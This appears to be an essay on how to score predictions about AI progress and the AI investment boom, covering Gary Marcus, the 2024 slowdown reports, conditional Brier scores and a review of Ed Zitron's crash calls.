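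Tests of those four qualities would settle the claim most directly, but Marcus didn't name any. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, is a broader test. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-4, released a year after the essay, scored 86.4%. By most accounts, much of GPT-4's improvement came from a larger pretraining run, so the condition roughly held and the returns were still large.

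Someone who kept using MMLU would have seen progress appear to stall soon afterward. The next two models gained only a few points. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% a year later. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Each of these models closed about a third of the gap between its predecessor's score and 93%.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The index shows no slowdown in the two years after Marcus wrote, but it can't show whether progress had been faster before he wrote, because its estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain.

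Marcus applied a looser standard to an optimist. The essay opens with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would read medical images better than radiologists within five years. Marcus replied that by 2022 not a single radiologist had lost their job to it. That counts against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't settle whether his forecast was right, because radiologists could keep their jobs even if deep learning read images better.

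Marcus later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. This is partly accurate, because he had written that predicting words better was not the deep comprehension that "true AI" would need. But it leaves out his suggestion that returns were already diminishing, the part anyone could check within a year or two.

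Marcus has also made bets that others can settle. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The bet covers every publicly known AI system, so a new training method can't void it.

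The terms of the bet show little about what Marcus believed, because risking $2,000 to win $20,000 is favorable to anyone who thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short. Brundage's side is favorable only to someone at least 91% sure that AI will do the eight tasks.

Marcus's clearest miss was an offhand remark in July 2025, when he dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, about AI's progress in maths as "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. If "pure fantasy" meant a 1% chance, his Brier score is 0.98.

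### The reports of November 2024

The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (2024) reported that the "basic building blocks" of AI products appeared to be improving more slowly. The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, said that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 and was not reliably better at programming.

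Pretraining loss is the natural measure for this claim. It is essentially the log score described earlier, applied to a model's predictions of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Laboratories used to keep their losses secret, but on November 22, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record for 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase.

The report was right for about a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 did little better on this measure than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast made in November 2024 that the loss would fall by less than 0.03 a year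 would have been right after 12 months but wrong after 24, because the average fall over the 24 months was about 0.07 a year.

Part of the change may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits it had little test data. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open models' losses on web pages, code and other writing, and found that the choice of test text matters little for those models.

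Some readers turned the report about pretraining into a forecast about AI in general. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a post on a Georgetown Law website, concluded that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end". Measures that Epoch AI later assembled show that progress had sped up. Its index began rising faster in April 2024, and Epoch AI also cites a 40% speed-up in October 2024 in the growth of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Neither change was clear in November 2024, because it takes several models to establish a new trend.

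### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Within days Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and The New Yorker ran an article by the computer scientist Cal Newport with the headline "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?" Like Greenspan's remark about irrational exuberance, the headline is a question, so no outcome can prove it wrong. To score it, a scorer would have to treat it as a forecast of little improvement and choose the period it covers.

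The disappointment with GPT-5 had some basis. OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. GPT-5 scores 150 on the original index. The two versions are not identical, but a gain of about one point in four months is far below the usual pace. Compared with GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and scores 127 on Anthropic's version, GPT-5 gained about 23 points in 15 months, which is faster than the trend. Whether progress had slowed therefore depends on the baseline, as it did with Moore's law.

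The pace did not fall over the following 15 months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. On Anthropic's version, its Claude Fable 5 scored 170 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 reached 179 by that November, a gain of about 23 points a year since GPT-5.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile, because it did not come from one. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had been code-named Orion.

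The claim of a stall does better on one measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found that progress had sped up on three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress may have been slower on tasks whose results are harder to check.

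### Bets that lapse when the condition fails

A conditional forecast works like a bet with a refund. Let A be "progress slows" and C be "developers only enlarge pretraining". A buyer pays a price p for a ticket that pays $1 if progress slows while the condition holds, and nothing if it doesn't slow. If the condition fails, the bet is off and the buyer gets p back. The buyer's expected gain is

P(A and C) + p × (1 − P(C)) − p = P(A and C) − p × P(C)

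which is zero when

p = P(A and C) / P(C)

This is the probability of a slowdown given that the condition holds, so the fair price of the ticket is the conditional forecast. A scorer can treat a Brier score in the same way:

Conditional Brier score = sum of (p − o)² over forecasts whose condition held / number of those forecasts

The rule is still proper. If a forecaster believes the conditional probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty on one forecast is the chance that the condition holds, multiplied by (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p = q, however unlikely the condition is.

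Suppose that in November 2024 a forecaster gave a 30% chance that developers would only enlarge pretraining. She gave an 80% chance of a slowdown in that case and a 10% chance otherwise. Her overall probability of a slowdown is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Readers who miss the "if" will take her forecast to be 80%, although she thinks a slowdown is unlikely. The table shows how a scorer should treat the two statements.

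| What happens | "80% if developers only enlarge pretraining" | "80% that progress slows" |
|---|---|---|
| Condition holds, progress slows | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Condition holds, no slowdown | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Condition fails, progress slows | Void | 0.04 |
| Condition fails, no slowdown | Void | 0.64 |

The last row shows what happened on Epoch AI's index. Because of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, the conditional claim's condition was not met, so that claim was void but not refuted, while the plain claim was wrong.

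The condition had failed before November 2024, because OpenAI had already released o1. The Marketing AI Institute quotes an OpenAI employee who made this point on November 10, writing that scaling now had two dimensions, the computing used in training and the computing used to answer. Laboratories also changed course at different times, so a forecast about "labs" has to name them. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

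Some evidence suggests that the voided claim might have come true. GPT-4.5, the closest thing to an experiment with larger pretraining alone, scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the index. That was 10 points above GPT-4o but below o1, which had reached 142.5 with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models and estimated that their scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss, about half of the 13.3 points a year at the open frontier. The remaining 6.4 points a year are a rough guess at what better pretraining contributed, and they are close to the 8 points a year before reasoning models. Better pretraining also includes better data and algorithms, so larger scale alone might have contributed less. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

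### Real conditions and excuses added later

The value of a conditional score depends on who decides that a forecast is void, and when. If someone makes ten forecasts at 90% and five come true, the Brier score is 0.41. If the forecaster can void four of the five misses by adding conditions afterward, the score improves to 0.14.

A conditional forecast must state its condition before the outcome, in words that a judge can apply without knowing whether progress slowed. The Information's report meets the first requirement. Its opening lines mention new techniques that OpenAI was developing to make up for the slowdown, and The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* quotes a later passage of the report about the industry's shift toward improving models after their initial training.

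Sparks gave a reason for his forecast, not a condition on it. He wrote that growth may be ending "as" larger datasets lose their effect, which asserts that they are losing it and that a slowdown follows. If the reason is true and the slowdown doesn't come, the forecast is wrong. If AI had stalled in 2025 despite reasoning models, Sparks's readers would have said he was right, so he has to accept the miss.

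| Claim | Condition stated at the time | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: scaling may be near diminishing returns | More data and larger models | Wrong on MMLU and Epoch AI's index |
| Marcus's later summary: scaling won't reach AGI | Scaling alone | Void, since developers no longer rely on it alone |
| The Information, 2024: base models are improving more slowly | None needed, as it is about pretraining | Right at OpenAI until early 2026 |
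| Sparks, 2024: explosive growth may be ending | None | Wrong |
| Newport's headline, 2025, read as a forecast | None | Wrong |

Marcus's essay is the hardest to classify. He wanted developers to combine deep learning with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. Reasoning models are still deep neural networks, so if his condition was "deep learning alone", it may still hold. His claim would then be that such systems won't become trustworthy, and scoring that would require a test of trustworthiness.

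### What voided forecasts cost

Voiding is fair to the forecaster, but it leaves the scorer with less data. If each condition has a 20% chance of holding, a forecaster who makes five conditional forecasts has a 33% chance of having none to score. Collecting 50 scored forecasts, still a small sample for calibration, would take about 250. The loss of data is serious because AGI forecasting already has few resolved forecasts, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. They still recommend conditional questions, because officials want to know how the future changes with their decisions.

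A conditional forecast also doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might be the reason they win, so the answer can be yes even if their policies do no harm.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers run out of ideas. If they do, there is an 80% chance that they fall back on only enlarging pretraining, and if they don't, a 10% chance. Suppose also that progress slows 90% of the time when they run out of ideas and 20% of the time when they don't, whichever method they use. A correct forecaster will then give a 74% chance of a slowdown if researchers only enlarge pretraining and 26% if they do something else, even though the choice of method has no effect on progress in this example.

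Alexander suggests adding more variables to the forecast, such as whether ideas have run out, until the cases being compared differ only in the choice being studied. This can produce a thousand combinations, too many for people to estimate but not for AI forecasters. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers now test causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

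Voiding costs less if forecasters give all three of the numbers in the November 2024 example. The scorer can then grade the chance that the condition holds, plus the forecast for whichever case occurs. With the log score, the parts add up to the score for the combined event. That forecaster gave a 70% chance that the condition would fail, and then a 90% chance of no slowdown:

−ln 0.7 − ln 0.9 = −ln 0.63 = 0.46

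Her prediction about pretraining alone remains untested, but she still has a record.

### Why a claim about compute is not a claim about capability

Many forecasts of a stall are really about compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Eden's argument for an AI winter, for example, included a limit on how much more compute would become available. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits on AI. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, included Anthropic's own losses, and 机器之心 reports the figures.

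Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The main AI safety laws in California and New York begin to apply at that level. A forecaster who correctly predicted that these runs would stay below 10²⁶ operations would still have been wrong to conclude that Claude would stop improving. If algorithms get three times as efficient each year, after two years a run of the same size can do what would have taken nine times the compute at the start.

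Pretraining loss is a better guide than compute, but it misses the gains from reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

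The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company uses its own text and units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Within each company, models with almost the same loss differ by 10 to 22 points. A scorer who looked only at loss would have recorded a stall from GPT-4o to o3.

Kaplan was arguing against a limit that would apply to his own company, and the figures are Anthropic's. His claim covers only the operations in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments and synthetic data use a great deal of it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many algorithmic improvements help only in large runs. In his invented example, one design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four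 times as efficient. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore depend on earlier growth in compute, so a shortage of compute could slow capability gains after a delay. Forecasters who expect this should state how long they think the delay will be.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored by group

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

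| Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open maths problem by about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | AI agents manage tasks of three hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
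| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | Not yet due; possibly too high |

Todd had also given AI a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year, which scores 0.90. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor calibration than a single miss, which proves little.

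People who expected very fast progress also made errors. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years, had AI improving faster than it did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%, which still makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts on his list. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

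Todd's explanation for his own errors shows how believing that progress might stall can distort a forecast. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old one, so he often forecast a point halfway between them. On Epoch AI's index, the slow trend adds 16 points in two years and the fast one adds 30, so a halfway forecast of 23 misses by seven points whichever trend holds. Forecasting 50% for each trend would have expressed his doubt better and given a scorer probabilities to grade.

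Todd chose the questions and graded his own answers, and many of the questions are about maths and programming, where AI improved fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by then. The misses also share a cause. Anyone who failed to foresee how well reinforcement learning would work was likely to underestimate maths, coding and revenue together, so the many underestimates may reflect a single error.

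## Ed Zitron's crash forecasts: scoring a repeated call

Todd made each of his forecasts once, so he could grade each of them once. Ed Zitron has made much the same forecast since March 2024: the AI boom is a bubble and is about to burst. He runs a small public relations firm, hosts a podcast and writes a newsletter, which has more than 80,000 subscribers according to a Wired profile quoted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). If the boom ends in a crash, many subscribers will remember that he predicted it, so his record is a good test case for the broken clock problem.

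### The calls

In *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper links to six articles in which Zitron presented the bubble as about to burst. She compares his piece from March 18, 2024, in which he asked "Have we reached Peak AI?", with one from April 21, 2026, in which he wrote that things were "beginning to unwind". In August 2026, Zitron wrote that his concerns about OpenAI's ability to survive had "only grown more pressing".

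Most of these calls have no deadline, but three give a scorer a date to work with:

| Call | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To survive longer than two years, OpenAI must meet five conditions (by August 2024) | August 2026 | OpenAI is still operating |
| The bubble will pop "No later than Q2 2026" (by November 2025) | June 30, 2026 | Missed |
| The bubble could burst within 18 months (August 2025) | About February 2027 | Not yet due |

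A scorer should leave out headlines that Zitron didn't write. A July 2024 video interview with him was titled "The A.I. Bubble is Bursting", according to *How we suffer under big tech's "Rot Economy"* (flabdablet, 2024), a post on the forum MetaFilter. The interviewer, Adam Conover, probably chose that title.

The third call comes from Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* (2025). He declined to write "a strict timeline", but he did define the event, which few crash forecasters do. He described the bubble bursting through a series of events in which big technology companies pull away from AI, investment dries up, and AI companies wither because they can't raise money, go public or find a buyer. Because he defined the burst as a collapse in funding, the fall in Nvidia's share price in the autumn of 2026 does not count in his favor.

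Parts of his definition can already be checked. He thought going public would be "nigh-on impossible" for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Anthropic did it on November 19, 2026, in a record $81 billion offering (HN Predictions, *The Ledger*, 2026). Start-ups can still find buyers. According to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, SpaceX has completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool maker Cursor. KPMG counted 42% more venture capital in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

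The February 2027 date is based on a remark by the venture capitalist Jon Sakoda, who said the industry would run out of money in six quarters if it kept investing at the pace of mid-2025. By KPMG's count, investment in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly three times that of two quarters earlier, which should have made the money run out sooner. Investors evidently found new money, so the date no longer has a basis, even though it hasn't passed.

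*AI Bubble 2027* also lists events that Zitron thought would have to happen, including slower growth at Nvidia, the collapse of OpenAI or Anthropic, and the collapse of CoreWeave, which builds AI data centers. Scoring each as a separate forecast due in February 2027 would give more information than a single verdict on whether the bubble burst.

### Luu's review

In the summer of 2026, Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, checked Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* The idea came from a Reddit post listing Zitron's failed predictions. The post appeared in a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, so Luu couldn't tell whether its author had picked the worst ones.

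In an earlier review of futurists, Luu read whole books, stopping when an author began to repeat earlier predictions. Under that rule, the review of Zitron would have ended after a few predictions. Luu instead asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favoring right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the linked posts. Luu sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT's reading of a post, usually when that reading would have made Zitron wrong.

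Luu then dropped three kinds of prediction. Some could never fail, such as a statement that a company would have to add subscriptions at some point. Some were not yet due or could not come true on any particular date, such as the claim that progress toward AGI will never happen. Others were nearly certain when Zitron made them.

Luu found that the remaining predictions, on both AI's abilities and its finances, were generally wrong:

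- **Big technology companies.** In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of its rivals knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026.
- **Gemini.** Google forecast 500 million users for its chatbot by the end of 2025. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google should fire its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million.
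- **Cursor.** By Luu's summary, Zitron expected a fire sale and thought even $10 billion implausible. The price was six times that.
- **Limits of the technology.** In 2024 Zitron argued that language models had made about as much progress as they could on hallucinations, the false statements that they present as fact. Luu considers both the forecast and the reasoning behind it wrong.

Heer points out in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that the misses Luu documented run to November 2025. Luu found that most later predictions were untestable or not yet due. Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". His record since November 2025 is therefore mostly right-censored, and it will stay that way if he gives no dates.

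Luu expects that the review contains several errors. In Luu's experience, a reviewer who reads many bad arguments in a row gets careless and can easily dismiss the occasional good point. ChatGPT and Claude found minor mistakes before publication. Afterward, a reader showed that a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Luu corrected the error and blamed it partly on Zitron's vague wording.

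A larger weakness is that one person judged everything and had a low opinion of Zitron's work, calling much of it "nonsense". ChatGPT's list is also not a random sample and probably favors predictions that other people have discussed. A stricter review would take every newsletter from a few randomly chosen months and have two people extract the forecasts without knowing the results. Luu thinks a team of independent raters would do better, but doubts that anyone would want to do the work. The clearest misses don't depend on the reviewer's opinion, however, since anyone can check the price of Cursor.

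### Why near-certain predictions should not count

Suppose a pundit makes ten real forecasts at 95% confidence and eight fail. The mean Brier score is 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The pundit then adds 90 statements such as "this company will either cover its costs or not", each at 99.9%, and all come true. The mean falls to 0.07, which looks excellent.

Luu dropped such statements by hand, but a scorer can also remove nearly all their effect with the skill formula used on Brooks's predictions. A reference forecaster would give the 90 statements 99.9% too, so they add almost nothing to the pundit's total or the reference's. If the reference gave each of the ten real forecasts a 20% chance, the pundit's skill would be about −3.5 with or without the 90 statements.

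### What Zitron did not say

According to the Reddit post, Zitron had forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round by the end of March 2026, so the prediction did not fail. Luu left it out because it was nearly certain to come true. OpenAI's own projections showed costs above revenue, so it would have to raise money or close.

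Zitron often expected OpenAI to find the money it needed. He wrote in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* that it would "likely prevail" in the funding round it was then negotiating, and in April 2025 he expected it to borrow another $5 billion or $6 billion that year. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, he also denied saying that OpenAI would "for sure collapse".

That post is harder to defend when judged by its conditions. Zitron hypothesized that to last longer than two years, OpenAI would have to manage its relationship with Microsoft, raise more money than any start-up in history, cut its costs enormously, find uses for its models that no researcher had yet thought possible, and have those uses both create and fully automate jobs. Naked Capitalism (2024) discussed the list in August 2024, so the two years have passed. OpenAI raised the money, and the cost of a given level of ability fell enormously.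 But researchers had already thought of coding assistants, so OpenAI survived without meeting the condition about new uses. Read strictly, the forecast failed, but elsewhere in the post Zitron gave OpenAI "a few more years", and on that reading the forecast is still open.

He also warned in *AI Bubble 2027* that the burst could take "upwards of a year". That describes past crashes reasonably well, but without a rule for when the burst begins, a scorer could count any bad quarter as the start and treat any good quarter as a pause.

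Some of Zitron's defenders say that he shouldn't be scored on timing. In a forum thread where simianwords had collected his failed forecasts, one commenter argued that nobody can time a bubble and that only his analysis matters. Recht (2026) makes a similar case in *The Reverent in the Right*, arguing that critics in general give diagnoses instead of forecasts. This defense is fair for an article that only describes OpenAI's losses, but not for "No later than Q2 2026", which is a forecast.

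A crash may still come, and the boom's survival so far is weak evidence against a moderate version of Zitron's view. Someone who gave the boom a 15% chance of ending each year from March 2024 would have given it a 64% chance of lasting until December 2026. If the yearly chance of ending were 50%, the chance of lasting that long would be 15%, and if it were 90%, 0.2%. How much the boom's survival counts against Zitron therefore depends on how sure he was, and he has given no number.

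### A crash in year six

Suppose an alarmist, a denier and a base-rate forecaster each state every January the chance of a crash that year. Nothing happens for five years, and the crash comes in the sixth. The alarmist's mean Brier score is

(5 × 0.9² + 0.1²) / 6 = 0.68

and the mean log score is

(5 × −ln 0.1 − ln 0.9) / 6 = 1.94

The table gives the scores of all three. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score after five quiet years | Brier score after the crash | Log score after the crash |
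|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist: 90% every year | 0.81 | 0.68 | 1.94 |
| Base rate: one in six every year | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Denier: 1% every year | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The alarmist scores worst even though the crash came. The denier leads until the last year, then falls behind the base rate, slightly on the Brier score and by much more on the log score.

Nobody could have known beforehand that one in six would fit exactly, but a forecaster who said 15% every year would also score 0.14 and 0.45. The alarmist would beat the denier only if the crash came in the first or second year. What each forecaster's followers earned is a separate question, as it was with the dot-com warnings.

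### Counting the calls

These scores treat each year as one forecast. If a scorer counts articles instead, a writer can improve their score by writing more when a crash looks close. Suppose a writer predicts a crash ten times a year for five years, then 100 times in the sixth year, when the crash comes. Of the 150 predictions, 100 (67%) came true within the year, but counted by year, only one of six (17%) did.

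The scorer should therefore fix a period beforehand and count all restatements within it as one forecast. HN Predictions similarly groups 14,035 forecasts from Hacker News, a technology forum, into 681 recurring topics. But a topic is too broad a unit for merging, because "AI will crash by 2026" and "AI will crash by 2030" belong to the same topic and need separate scores.

The probability also has to match the period being scored. If a forecaster gives a crash a 90% chance within a year, the equivalent chance for each quarter is 44% at a constant hazard rate, because four quarters with a 56% chance of no crash leave about a 10% chance of no crash all year. Scoring the yearly figure every quarter would make an overconfident forecaster look worse than they are.

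When a deadline passes without a crash, the scorer records a miss and enters any new date as a new forecast. Otherwise a forecaster could keep moving the date and never be wrong. Zitron wrote in a single sentence that he stood by his prediction and was giving up attaching dates. He can do both, but the dated prediction still counts. According to Heer, when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in those two years. That learning should improve the scores of his later forecasts without changing the old scores.

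### Turning strong words into probabilities

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed fixed meanings for such terms, including about 93% for "almost certain" and about 75% for "probable".

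Zitron's language is much stronger. Luu would put some of Zitron's statements at "6 9s or above", meaning at least 99.9999%, and argues that a single miss at that confidence shows extreme overconfidence. The Brier penalty for a miss is almost the same at 99.9999% as at 99%, but the log penalty rises from 4.6 at 99% to 13.8 at 99.9999%. A scorer who has to guess the probability should therefore rely mainly on the Brier score, because the log score would depend too heavily on the guess.

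The harsh reading may also be unfair. Saying that an executive should lose his job over a forecast is an insult as well as a statement of confidence. The next table uses milder numbers:

| Zitron's statement | Probability we assign | Did it come true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini won't reach 500 million users by the end of 2025 | 99% | No | 0.98 |
| Cursor won't sell for as much as $10 billion | 95% | No | 0.90 |
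| The bubble will pop by mid-2026, in answer to "If you had to guess" | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| OpenAI will "likely" complete its 2024 funding round | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |

The mean is 0.58. Cutting the first two probabilities to 70% lowers it to 0.35, which is still worse than the score for saying 50% each time. This is only an illustration, not his overall score, because Luu chose two of the four as examples of bad misses. A fair overall score would need someone who doesn't know the outcomes to assign the probabilities, using a scale published beforehand.

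### Scoring the reasons

Luu notes that a forecaster can have good reasons and bad luck, or be right every time for the wrong reasons. A crash would show only whether the prediction came true, so the scorer should grade the reasons as separate forecasts. Zitron's reasons have changed. Piper writes that in 2024 and 2025 he argued that companies weren't really using AI and would run out of cash before it improved, and that in 2026 he turned to allegations of fraud. She found the first argument plausible in 2024.

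| Reason | Result |
|---|---|
| Generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" (2024) | Wrong |
| It "isn't getting much more efficient" (2024) | Wrong; Piper reports that GPT-4's level of ability now costs about a thousandth as much |
| OpenAI will need more money than any start-up has ever raised (2024) | Right |
| Models are "basically the same as they were a year ago" (January 2026) | Wrong on most measures |
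| OpenAI probably counts free usage as revenue (2026) | Unproven; he said he had no proof |

Zitron correctly predicted how much money OpenAI would need, but he was wrong about whether the technology would improve enough to attract that money. In 2024 he doubted that OpenAI could survive, partly because he thought the sums it needed were unprecedented. The largest funding round he could find from the previous decade was $14 billion, and OpenAI has since raised almost nine times as much in one round.

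Zitron has also broken news about OpenAI's finances. Heer, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, describes documents Zitron obtained that show a $38.5 billion loss in 2025. The Financial Times verified them and added context that made the loss look much less dramatic. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argues that the leak settled an open question about the bubble against him. Worries about OpenAI's finances don't depend on Zitron, however. Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025), which is sympathetic to him, quotes Marcus on the $1.4 trillion in obligations OpenAI was taking on with $13 billion in revenue.

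Piper makes a stronger case for a crash than the one she finds in Zitron's newsletter. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned money by running GPT-5, but not enough to repay the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. If that continues, competition could bankrupt OpenAI, Anthropic or both even while people keep paying for AI. Zitron can't use this argument because he denies that running the models is profitable at all. If a crash happened this way, his forecast would be correct even though an important reason he gave for it was wrong.

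She also notices that two of his reasons conflict. He says that companies are building far more data centers than they can use, and that many of the planned data centers aren't getting built. Both may be partly true, but the more of the planned centers go unbuilt, the less harm overbuilding can do. If she counted both reasons in his favor, she would give him credit for warning of both too much construction and too little.

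### Optimists with slipping dates

Zitron's defenders often reply that AI's promoters are wrong too. In the thread that simianwords started, one joked that for two or three years AI had been six months away from taking all white-collar jobs. Luu answers that other people's misses don't make Zitron's any smaller. The promoters' forecasts should still be scored the same way. A promoter who gave 90% to each of five six-month deadlines and missed them all would have a Brier score of 0.81, the same as the alarmist after five quiet years.

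An optimist who keeps moving the deadline can look prescient in the end. Suppose someone says every January that human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving within five years, and it arrives in year 15. The first ten forecasts fail and the last five succeed, for a mean Brier score of 0.44. Someone who said one in three each time would have scored a better 0.22.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has long forecast rapid progress in AI, claims that 86% of his predictions have been accurate. In a 2022 review comparing futurists, Luu put the figure at 7%. Luu chose whom to check from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so at least the choice of names was independent. The 79-point gap must come largely from which predictions each grader counts and how much of a prediction has to come true, because it is too large to come from a few disputed cases. An independent grader applying one written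 rule to every prediction would narrow it. Neither figure accounts for how sure Kurzweil was of each prediction, so neither measures his calibration.

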